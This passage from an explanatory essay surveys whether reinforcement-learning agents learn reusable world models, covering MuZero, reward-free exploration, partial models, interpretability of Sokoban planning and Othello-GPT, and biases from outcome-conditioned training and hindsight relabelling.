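Jinke He and colleagues tested whether the model that a MuZero agent learns can evaluate policies other than the agent's own. They trained 80 agents on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. Even for MuZero's own policy, prediction errors grew as the model predicted more steps ahead, and they were larger for sequences of actions that MuZero was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same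 agents learned later.

The researchers then stopped the learned policy from guiding the search, so the search considered all actions evenly. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and worked only partly in Cart Pole. MuZero's normal search partly avoids this problem because the learned policy steers it towards actions for which the model's predictions are fairly accurate.

The goal stayed the same in all these tests. A new goal would add another problem, because the model predicts only the reward it was trained on. If MuZero learned to represent the red and blue bins with the same numbers, retraining only the part that predicts reward could not separate them. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that the model learned better internal states in board games than in Atari games, and that planning could correct some of the model's errors.

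Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, identify a flaw that appears when a model of this kind includes chance. The training method compares the value of one outcome drawn from the model with the value of one real outcome, so it penalises the model for varying at all. Suppose the model gives the two bins a total probability of *q*. Leaving out a constant for the real chute's randomness, the average penalty is

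$$(q-0.9)^2+q(1-q)=0.81-0.8q$$

This is smallest when *q* = 1, so training favours a model in which parcels never land on the floor. If the real chute worked only 30% of the time, training would favour a model in which it never worked. The resulting overconfidence can be optimistic or pessimistic. Voelcker and colleagues correct it by drawing at least two outcomes from the model, estimating their variance and subtracting it.

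A deterministic model can avoid the problem by predicting a single imaginary outcome worth 0.9. That value is correct for the original goal, but the model needn't include the probability of landing in either bin.

In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) say that learned models are generally tied to the task they were trained on. To make models easier to reuse, they design one that predicts reward from only certain symbolic parts of the state and learns separately to reconstruct its observations. It can then handle new rewards without more experience, as long as those rewards depend on the same symbols.

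*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that learn from experience without rewards, then infer a new goal from a few states labelled with their rewards. One achieved about 80% of the performance of agents trained specifically for each task. These methods cover goals whose rewards are weighted sums of a set of features, so they too are neutral only among those goals.

### What it costs to prepare for every goal

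*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much more experience an agent needs if it doesn't know its goal in advance. The agent first explores without rewards. It then receives a reward function and must find a nearly optimal policy using only the data it has collected, so the data must be sufficient for every possible reward function.

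Preparing for every goal takes a number of episodes that grows as *S*²*A*/*ε*², where *S* is the number of states, *A* is the number of actions and *ε* is the allowed shortfall. For one known reward, the number grows as *SA*/*ε*². Preparing for every goal therefore takes roughly *S* times as many episodes, leaving aside the length of an episode.

A chute that leads to 100 equally likely bins shows where the extra factor comes from. If the robot knows that 50 particular bins count, it can estimate the chute's value from 100 drops with an average error of about 0.04. But about 37 of the bins will be empty, and others will hold two or three parcels. If someone then chooses a goal that rewards exactly the bins that received more than their share, the robot will overestimate the chute's value by about 0.37. Reducing that error to 0.04 takes about 10,000 drops, 100 times as many. The proof by Jin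 and colleagues uses a similar state with many almost equally likely outcomes, and repeats it throughout the environment.

Even this agent doesn't learn the whole transition function accurately. It can ignore states it has almost no chance of reaching under any policy, because they barely affect the value of any goal.

Preparing for a long list of goals takes far fewer samples than preparing for all possible goals. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier method for *N* reward functions that needs samples in proportion to log *N*, whereas preparing for all reward functions adds a factor of *S*, the number of states. In an environment with 1,000 states, preparing for a million goals would multiply the number of samples by about 14 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and episode length.

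The extra experience an agent needs also depends on how much structure the states share. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) consider "linear" environments, in which *d* features determine the transitions and rewards. The experience needed grows as *d*² whether or not the agent knows its reward while exploring.

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, tested reward-free exploration by comparing 24 ways of motivating an agent without a task, such as rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states or for being surprised. Each agent trained a predictive model on its experience, and the researchers then used that model to train a policy for a task.

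In simulated body-control tasks, many of these policies did as well as agents trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the best policy reached only 51% of the task-trained agents' performance. After 500,000 steps of further training with the Craftax task reward, the best agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The latter would have needed about 3.1 million steps to match that score.

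But exploring without a task had already taken 5 million steps, so it didn't save any steps overall. It would with a second goal, if that goal saved as many steps as the first.

### When a narrower model works better

A limited agent may have to choose between a model that fits the world well overall and one that is accurate for the agent's own goal. Grimm and colleagues prove that an agent that picks the model that best fits the data can miss an available model that would give exactly the right values.

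Suppose the robot's model of the original chute is too crude to give the blue bin and the floor different probabilities. The closest fit to the data is 0.7 for red and 0.15 for each of the others, which values the chute at 0.85 if either bin counts. A model with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 fits the data less well but gives the correct value of 0.9. If a courier could deliver the parcel with probability 0.87, the robot would correctly choose the chute only if it used the second model. If only the red bin counted, the first model would give the correct value of 0.7, while the second would give 0.8.

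People seem to plan with narrow models too. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked participants to move a dot through mazes containing several obstacles. According to their theory, a person plans with only a subset *c* of the obstacles, chosen to maximise

$$\text{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

VOR is the "value of representation", $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the resulting plan works in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in the subset. Each step lowers $U(\pi_c)$ by 1, so including an obstacle raises VOR only if it saves more than one step.

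In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported being more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include. The researchers then designed mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. The theory also predicted how well people remembered the obstacles in these mazes.

People might have remembered some obstacles just from looking at the maze or moving through it. To check, the researchers showed the same mazes to people who had no route to plan, and had others follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. The theory still helped explain the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for these results. Compared with ten alternatives, it was also one of the two best single predictors on all nine measures.

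In the theory, a planning model that leaves out an obstacle represents that part of the maze as open. The model can therefore make false predictions, and which ones it makes depends on the goal. People may still know more about the maze than their planning model includes. The participants could see the whole maze while planning, at least at first, and might have built a different model if the goal had moved. The experiments didn't test this, because each new goal came with a new maze.

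It is also unclear how people find the right subset. To calculate the theory's predictions, Ho and colleagues planned with every possible combination of obstacles, or 128 combinations for a maze with seven obstacles. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, in which a person starts to simulate a plan, looks where the simulation leads and adds relevant objects along the way. Their computer model makes useful predictions despite including only a few of the objects.

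### Partial models and language models

Some narrow models are useful for many tasks. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) study partial models, which predict the effects of only some actions in some states. They choose these actions and states using "affordances", meaning actions that are likely to have their intended result in the current state. For example, a robot arm can pick up a red block if nothing is on top of it, whether its task is to build a tower or clear the table. They call the intent to pick up the block "task-agnostic". Stacking it on a blue block is a task-specific intent because it makes sense only for some tasks.

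They prove a version of the theorem by Richens and colleagues for a deterministic agent that performs well on most tasks of up to *n* steps. On any given task, the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible by more than *ζ* with a probability below *δ*. An observer can then estimate the transition probabilities for the afforded actions. The chance that an estimate is wrong by at least *φ* + *ε* is at most

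$$\frac{\rho^{\,n\varepsilon}}{1-\rho},\qquad \phi=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}},\qquad \rho=2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

For example, if *n* = 100, *ζ* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the chance of an error above about 0.105 is at most 3%. If *δ* is 0.2, the theorem guarantees nothing about errors of that size at this depth. The theorem does not cover actions outside the affordance set.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which seems unrealistic. A robot that overestimates how often a door opens will tend to make the same mistake on many similar tasks.

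A second theorem concerns planning. Suppose there are 20 possible actions, and a task requires a particular sequence of five. Random search takes 3.2 million attempts on average. If the partial model narrows the choice to four actions, the search takes only 1,024, but if the model excludes a necessary action, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore add a small chance of trying the excluded actions, and adjust that chance during the search. For a sequence of length *L*, this multiplies the number of attempts by at most *e*(2*L* + 3). In the example, the search would take at most about 36,000 attempts.

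A test of partial models used a language model to predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated tabletop. In one condition, the search could consider any action. In another, the language model first listed the afforded actions, and the search considered only those. A third condition used a correct list written by a program. The table gives the averages over four runs with three blocks.

| Model | Search score | Simulations needed | Calls to the language model | Steps to finish the task |
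|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | More than 4 | 40 | More than 10 |
| Partial | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial, with correct affordances | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The partial model also earned more reward in the simulator with five blocks (1.56 against 0.79) and with seven (0.21 against −0.84), though four runs is a small sample. The same language model predicted the next state in the full and partial conditions, so the benefit came from considering fewer actions. The experiment didn't involve recovering a model from an agent's policy, so it didn't test the first theorem. Because the instruction was always to move the blocks close together, the results suggest that the list of task-agnostic intents remains useful with more blocks, but not that it works for new goals.

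### How wide the family of goals must be

Nayebi observes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test, so a model can be goal-independent only relative to some family of goals. Letcher and colleagues calculate how many goals are enough to determine the full transition function when an observer knows the exact value the agent places on each action.

| Possible results of each action | Number of goals that is enough |
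|---|---|
| One, with certainty | 1 |
| Up to *N*, and the observer knows which | *N* − 1 |
| Up to *N*, and the observer doesn't know which | 2*N* − 1 |

The chute has three known results, so two goals are enough. If any state can follow any action, the family needs about as many goals as there are states, for example a separate goal of reaching each state.

These numbers hold for almost all reward functions, but some of the most common ones are exceptions. In a maze where the only reward is for reaching the exit, a square's value depends only on its distance from the exit. Two squares that are equally far away have the same value, so one goal isn't enough to distinguish them, even if every move is deterministic. Adding small random rewards to the squares would solve this.

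The goals must also differ enough that small errors in the values do not matter. Suppose one goal values both bins at 1, and another values red at 1 and blue at 0.99. The chute is worth 0.9 under the first goal and 0.898 under the second. The difference implies that the blue bin's probability is 0.2, but an error of 0.001 in either of the chute's values would change that estimate by 0.1.

An observer who sees only the agent's choices needs many more goals than one who knows the agent's values. In an environment with 20 states and up to five unknown results for each action, nine goals are enough if the observer knows the values, while the choice-based method by Richens and colleagues could take about 20,000. However, an agent can choose correctly without having correct values. For example, no single model fits the square-root robot's values, because the ramp's two probabilities would add up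 to more than 1.

In practice, a few goals can be enough to recover an accurate world model, even when the theory requires infinitely many. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions. They extracted a world model by adjusting a candidate until its predicted next states were consistent with the agent's values. The model was very accurate, although the values were not. The researchers used it to train new policies, which were nearly optimal for reaching a more distant position, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular speed of rotation.

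None of the original goals specified a speed, but the arm's speed affects where its tip goes next, so the agent's values depended on it. The values would contain no information about a variable that never affects any of the goals, like the workshop fuse. The arm's movements are also deterministic, and the theory requires the fewest goals in that case. In a grid of four rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered almost perfect models with one goal when moves were deterministic, four goals when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random.

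## Whether the model is a separate, reusable part of the agent

Letcher and colleagues recovered an accurate model of a simulated arm from an agent's values, then used it to train policies for new goals. But the researchers, not the agent, recovered and reused the model, and the theorems don't establish whether an agent can do either itself.

Evidence that an agent uses the same model for every goal has to come from limits on what the agent can store or from inside trained networks. Some trained networks do have shared, reusable parts. So far, most of these parts represent the present situation, perform general-purpose operations or represent plans, rather than predict what each action will do.

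### A table with an answer for every goal

The engineer's table, which stores the best action for every goal and situation, satisfies the theorems but contains no probabilities. A natural objection is that no agent could store such a table. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals is doubly exponential, roughly $2^{2^{n|S||A|}}$ at depth *n* for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. The delivery robot has three states and two actions, but a table covering every goal of depth two would need about 10¹²³³ rows.

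This reply relies on two premises that the theorems don't include. One is that the agent has too little capacity to store every answer. The other is that the agent learned from a sample of goals and still does well on the rest, which a table of trained answers could not do. Both premises are plausible for a capable trained network, but neither guarantees a separate model.

The proofs use so few goals that limited capacity matters less than one might expect from the huge number. With ten questions for each of the delivery robot's 18 possible transitions, a table of 180 answers would be enough.

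A designer could also compress the table without creating a shared model. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the robot could store one switching point for each of the 2,000 transitions, plus 400 directions for getting from any state to any other. The switching points contain the whole transition function, but the directions don't depend on them. If workers gritted the ramp and someone corrected its switching point, the robot would answer questions about the ramp correctly but still follow its old directions, even if those directions avoided the ramp.

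The premise about generalisation is more promising, but it depends on which goals training leaves out. A robot that has learned what to do for the goal "more than three successes in ten pushes" can do the same for eleven pushes without any model of the door. Copying the answer from the most similar training goal fails when a new goal combines parts that training never combined. 2,000 transitions give 4 million ordered pairs and 8 billion ordered triples. If an agent trained on a few thousand pairs and did well on all the others, it would probably be combining something it had learned about each transition separately. Success on new combinations is therefore better evidence of reuse than success on more goals of a familiar kind.

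Scale also makes the theorems' premise harder to meet. Lu and colleagues prove that any less-than-optimal deterministic agent that responds only to the current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that does 95% as well as possible on a task does only about 8% as well as possible on a goal that requires succeeding at that task 50 times in a row.

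Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. At the sticky door, the robot would choose between exactly *r* successes in ten pushes and exactly *r* + 1. It prefers three successes to either two or four, which gives an estimate of 3.5/11, or 0.32. With a failure rate of 0.1, their theorem limits the error to about 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the original theorem with ten pushes. This shows which parts of the environment the agent knows about, but not that the agent itself has separate parts, because the method still relies only on choices.

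### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected internal models altogether. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can look whenever it needs to know something. Richens and colleagues summarise his view as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from a loop of perception and action. They accept that model-free agents able to handle many tasks have largely supported this view, but also point to growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models.

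Their theorem conflicts with Brooks less than it might seem. It proves that a competent agent's behaviour contains certain information, while Brooks denied that the agent needs an explicit representation. A robot made entirely of reflexes could be consistent with both claims if its reflexes made it competent enough.

The theorem does show that an agent can't substitute observation for knowledge when it has to commit to a choice before it acts. At the sticky door, the robot chooses left or right before its first push. If the goal let it try the door a hundred times before choosing, a robot that knew nothing about the door could count the successes and do almost as well as one with a perfect model. Many everyday tasks allow this kind of trial. Richens and colleagues suggest that tasks that don't allow it may have mattered in evolution, since an animal that risks death on its first attempt can't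 learn by repeating it.

### How to tell a model from a table

Researchers who can look inside a network have several tests available, and they support different conclusions.

| Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|
| A simple classifier recovers a fact from the network's activity | The information is present |
| Editing that activity changes behaviour in the expected way | The agent uses the information in the task tested |
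| One edit has the right effect under many goals | The goals share one record |
| The agent learns a new task from very little data | It can reuse what it has learned |

The third test would be the most direct way to distinguish the engineer's table from a shared model. A researcher would raise the robot's internal estimate of the ramp's reliability and check whether its choices changed correctly for workshop deliveries, yard deliveries and every other goal. None of the experiments described here runs this test on a transition probability in an agent trained on reward.

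Richens and colleagues warn that tests that edit an agent's internal picture of the world can be circular. These tests expect the agent to respond sensibly to the edit, but by the theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent that responds well to such changes must already have a causal model. The warning applies if researchers assume a sensible response, for example by treating every failed edit as a sign that they edited the wrong place. It applies much less to an experiment that compares the edit with a control and could have failed.

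They also point out that it can be unclear whether a classifier has found a model in the agent or has learned part of the model itself. Recovering a model from the agent's choices avoids this problem, but can miss knowledge that the agent uses badly, perhaps because of planning mistakes.

### What several tasks do to one network

Training on several tasks can change how a network stores information that all of them need. Suppose a network tracks a robot's position in a yard. Its representation is "abstract", or disentangled, if it encodes east–west position the same way at every north–south position. A decoder trained to read east–west position in the southern half of the yard would then also work in the northern half.

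Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract Representations Emerge Naturally in Neural Networks Trained to Perform Multiple Tasks*, found that networks developed abstract representations as they were trained on more classification tasks that depended on the same variables. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel tested this further in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024). They trained recurrent networks on several tasks that depended on two variables, then trained a decoder on three quarters of the space of possible values and tested it on the remaining quarter. Across five networks, the median *r*² was 0.96 in the unfamiliar quarter and 0.97 in the familiar ones, where 1 would be perfect. The gap narrowed as they added tasks. The result also held with different kinds of noise, correlated inputs and curved boundaries between the categories.

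A simple case suggests why more tasks help. Suppose that in each task, the network uses noisy readings to estimate the probability that a robot is on a given side of a line. That probability depends on the robot's distance from the line, so the estimates for two crossing lines determine the robot's position. A second line parallel to the first would add nothing. This explanation requires accurate probabilities. If training rewarded only the choice of side, the network could choose correctly without representing the distance.

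These experiments are good evidence that training on several tasks can make information easier to reuse. They are weaker evidence that it creates a shared part, because the designers built the networks to compute all their answers from the same hidden layer, just as Berke and colleagues built their simulated agents to share perception across tasks. The networks' variables also described the present situation and did not predict the effect of an action.

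Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) came closer to testing for separate parts in *Flexible Multitask Computation in Recurrent Networks Utilizes Shared Dynamical Motifs*. Their networks performed one task at a time, specified by an input, as in a goal-conditioned policy. The networks reused patterns of activity to carry out the same operations in different tasks. For example, tasks that required remembering a direction used the same "ring attractor", a loop of stable states that can hold any angle. In networks whose units could only have positive activity, clusters of units carried out these operations, and disabling a cluster impaired the tasks that relied on it. The networks could also reuse the operations to learn new tasks quickly.

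This is evidence of separate, reusable parts, but the parts handle functions like memory and decision-making. They are closer to shared skills than to a shared model of what the environment will do.

More recent work suggests caution about identifying any single model inside a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained small networks to compute between one and six logic gates in parallel from the same two inputs, then counted how many interpretations of the computation fitted each network. The count fell as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. So training on more tasks can reduce the ambiguity, but several interpretations may still fit a network trained on only a few.

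### Plans inside a model-free agent

The strongest evidence from an agent trained on reward comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had no built-in world model and had trained on 250 million moves. Each puzzle had four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid.

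The researchers trained linear classifiers on the agent's internal activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the agent's activity contained information about its future moves that was hard to read directly from the board.

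Bush and colleagues displayed the predictions for every square and saw connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent built these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. It sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a puzzle, its extra computation made the predictions more accurate.

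They then edited the agent's plans in puzzles they had designed with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They changed its activity to represent never taking the short route and starting along the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, planned edit | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route, planned edit | Box's route, random edit |
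|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits used as a control usually failed, which makes it hard to dismiss the result as circular. The agent clearly uses the plans that the classifiers found. During training, it began to benefit from extra computation only after the classifiers could decode its plans well.

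The experiment also gives some support to the argument from scale. Sokoban is nominally a single task, but each puzzle puts the walls, boxes and targets in different places, so the agent in effect faces a new goal each time. It could not have stored a solution for every puzzle, and it learned to work out solutions instead.

But the classifiers recovered the agent's plan, meaning what it was going to do and where the boxes would go as a result, which is not the same as a world model. To plan well, the network probably needs some version of the rule that a pushed box moves one square unless something blocks it. Bush and colleagues did not isolate that rule, edit it or test whether the agent could use it for a different purpose, such as keeping boxes away from the targets.

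The network's convolutional design also encouraged sharing because it applied the same connections at every square, so anything the network learned about pushing a box in one corner was available everywhere else. The network also repeated its computation three times before each move, which suits a step-by-step search. The researchers found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

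### Othello boards and legal moves

Researchers have also looked for world models in networks trained to predict sequences. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Classifiers could recover the board state from the network's activity, and editing that activity changed which moves the network predicted. This showed that the network contained this information and used it for its one task.

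Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether such networks use the same information when they learn something new. They trained an already trained network a little further on an invented task whose answer depended only on the true state. For example, they might label each Othello board 0 or 1 at random. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two games that lead to the same board, and should be able to give different answers for different boards.

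They repeated this with many invented tasks and compared the results with those from networks that learned the same tasks from scratch. They also tested a much simpler world, where an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

| World and network | Same state, same answer: from scratch | Same state, same answer: pretrained | Different states, different answers: from scratch | Different states, different answers: pretrained |
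|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Line, transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Othello, LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Pretraining greatly helped the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the line task. On Othello, Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network, and pretraining made all of them worse at distinguishing different boards.

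A likely reason is that the networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. A network could group positions on the line in the same way, since the three middle positions all allow the same moves. Such grouping is to be expected from training on a single objective, because the original task didn't require the networks to distinguish between boards while they allowed the same next moves.

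The grouping had practical drawbacks. Networks that scored better on these tests were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which colour had more pieces.

These results are compatible with Othello-GPT, because a classifier can recover a board from a network's activity even if the network doesn't rely on the board when it learns a new task. They also don't show that training on many goals fails, because the networks had been trained only to predict the next move. If the original training had included questions about piece counts and edge squares, the networks would have had to give different answers for boards with the same legal moves.

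### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly.

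To find out what rule the network was following, the researchers trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

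Part of this comparison may be unfair. A planet's orbit reveals very little about its own mass, because a planet twice as heavy experiences twice the force but follows almost the same path. So the network may have been unable to work out the size of the force in an unfamiliar solar system, while the comparison model had the masses. This does not explain the network's poor predictions within our own solar system, where each planet's mass is constant and the force on it depends only on its distance and direction from the sun.

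*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the design of the network. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear function of the codes recovered the true coordinates with an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of representing a force that depends on them.

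Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise during training, so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, much as Kepler had. To obtain something more like Newton's account, they had to restrict how much of the past the network could see. Over a short interval Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

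$$r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2r(t)-r(t-\Delta t)+a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where *r* is its position and *a* its acceleration. A network that sees only the last two positions needs the acceleration, which comes from the force. A network with a long history can fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue the curve. In their experiments, networks with short histories represented forces and networks with long histories represented ellipses.

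Both methods predict ordinary orbits well, but a network that calculates forces is more reusable than a fitted ellipse. If a second star entered the system, the network could add another force, while the ellipse would be wrong. Removing a shortcut rather than adding tasks produced the more reusable model in this case. As in the premise about limited capacity, the network could no longer succeed by using the less general method.

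*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises the further concern that adapting a network to test it can corrupt what it had learned. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence that the network lacked the information. This matters less for reuse, since a model that is corrupted by a little further training is not much help with a new task.

### Do more tasks leave only one solution?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue more generally that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, and that these representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their arguments is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave fewer possible solutions.

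The first step is sound, and it resembles the result that adding goals can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models. But a smaller set may still contain very different solutions. The engineer's table and a shared world model give the same answers on any finite list of tasks, so adding tasks never rules out the table by itself. Vafa and colleagues similarly note that many different models can perform equally well on the same predictive task.

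Huh and colleagues also argue that larger networks are more likely to find the best shared representation and that deep networks favour simple solutions. The argument about size is in tension with the reply to the lookup table, which depends on the agent being too small to store separate answers. A larger network has more room for them. If larger networks do converge on shared models, their preference for simple solutions would have to be strong enough to keep them from using that room to store separate answers.

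Huh and colleagues compared which items different networks treat as most similar. Language models that performed better agreed more closely with vision models, but the highest agreement was only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference. They also acknowledge that robotics has no standard way to represent the state of the world comparable to those for images and text.

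Even if networks agreed closely, they would mainly agree in how they represent images and sentences. Two networks could represent the same photographs of ramps and lifts in exactly the same way and still predict differently where the ramp leads.

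## How wishful estimates can survive training on many goals

A wishful estimate is a probability estimate distorted by what the agent wants or is asked to achieve. The square-root robot makes such estimates and still chooses correctly, so reward can't correct them. Some common training methods create wishful estimates even when the agent trains on many goals. These estimates may lead the agent to choose badly, in which case it lacks the competence that Richens and colleagues assume.

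### Imitating whatever came before success

One way to train a goal-conditioned policy is to collect records of past behaviour, label each one with its outcome, and train a network to predict the action from the situation and the outcome. A user then states the outcome they want, and the agent takes the action the network predicts. Decision Transformer (2021) works this way. Every outcome in the records serves as a goal, so the network trains on many goals.

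Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that always yields 5, or a gamble that yields 5 half the time and a loss otherwise. The records contain 10 safe actions and 90 gambles. All 10 safe actions and 45 of the gambles ended in 5, so gambles make up 82% of the episodes that ended in 5. When a user asks for 5, the agent copies that proportion. It gambles 82% of the time and succeeds only 59% of the time, although the safe action would succeed every time.

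The agent treats luck as if it were under its control. It never loses the gamble in the episodes that teach it how to get 5, and never wins it in the episodes that teach it how to get a loss. The implied chance of winning is therefore 1 under the first goal and 0 under the second, while the true chance is 0.5 under both.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove exactly when this kind of training works. Given unlimited data, the agent can reliably achieve an outcome *z* if and only if

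$$P(s_t\mid \text{history})=P(s_t\mid \text{history},\ \text{outcome}=z)$$

In other words, learning that an episode ended in *z* must not change the probability of any next state, given the states and actions so far. The gamble fails this test. A deterministic environment always passes, because the history determines the next state. Paster and colleagues say most benchmarks for this kind of training are deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the problem.

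They tested three tasks that involve chance. One was a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, in which the agent earns 1 point for making a tile worth 128. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames did not help the outcome-conditioned agent. The table gives the best average score, out of 1, for two of the tasks.

| Task | Trained on outcomes | Trained on average outcomes | Conservative Q-learning, which estimates values |
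|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

(The third task, Connect Four, points the same way, but the paper's text and table give different scores for the outcome-conditioned agent.)

The middle column shows their correction, ESPER. It sorts episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group does not help a separate network predict what the environment will do next. It then labels each episode with its group's average return. If the loss in the example is 5, the gambles average 0 and the safe actions average 5, so a request for 5 now leads to the safe action. ESPER therefore depends on a network that learns from its prediction errors, the check that training on reward alone lacks. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that ESPER may fail where that network can't learn the environment well.

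### How a second goal can make things worse

Another possible remedy is to retrain the agent on its own attempts. This works if users always ask for 5. Every safe action ends in 5 but only half the gambles do, so each round of retraining halves the odds of gambling. The share of gambles falls from 82% to 69%, then 53%, then 36%.

Now suppose half the requests are for 5 and half are for a loss, and the agent retrains on all its latest attempts together. It always gambles when a user asks for a loss, and half of those gambles win. The wins then become examples of how to get 5. The share of requests for 5 on which the agent gambles rises from 82% to 83%, then 85%, and slowly approaches 100%. If only a quarter of the requests are for a loss, the share settles at one third.

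The second goal does harm here because some attempts at it achieve the first goal by luck. The designer could avoid this by retraining the agent for each goal only on attempts at that goal. But then the agent could not use what it learned from one goal to pursue another, which is a large part of the appeal of training on many goals.

### Counting failures as successes

Hindsight relabelling shares experience between goals in a similar way. An agent with a difficult goal may almost never succeed, so it has little to learn from. Hindsight Experience Replay, introduced in 2017, stores a failed attempt as an attempt at whatever outcome it reached. This relabelling makes every such attempt a success, as *GCHR* (2025) points out.

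*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes this as the most common form of relabelling and explains that relabelling is legitimate because the goal the agent was given doesn't affect how the environment responds. The delivery robot's lift, for example, works equally well whatever the user asked for. The bias comes from choosing the new goal after seeing the result.

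Suppose users request 100 trips to the workshop and 100 to the yard. The robot already usually chooses a sensible route, taking the ramp on 95 of the workshop trips and the lift on 95 of the yard trips. It tries the other route on the rest. It stores each trip twice, once with the original goal and once with the place it reached as the goal. It then uses all the records whose goal is the workshop to estimate each route's chance of reaching the workshop.

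| Route | Trips meant for the workshop | Average number that arrive | Relabelled successes | Estimated chance | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 95 | 76 | 80 | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| Lift | 5 | 2.5 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The robot now prefers the lift for workshop deliveries, although the ramp is much better. Nearly all of the lift's relabelled successes come from failed trips to the yard. The robot has few failures to offset them, because it rarely took the lift when its goal was the workshop.

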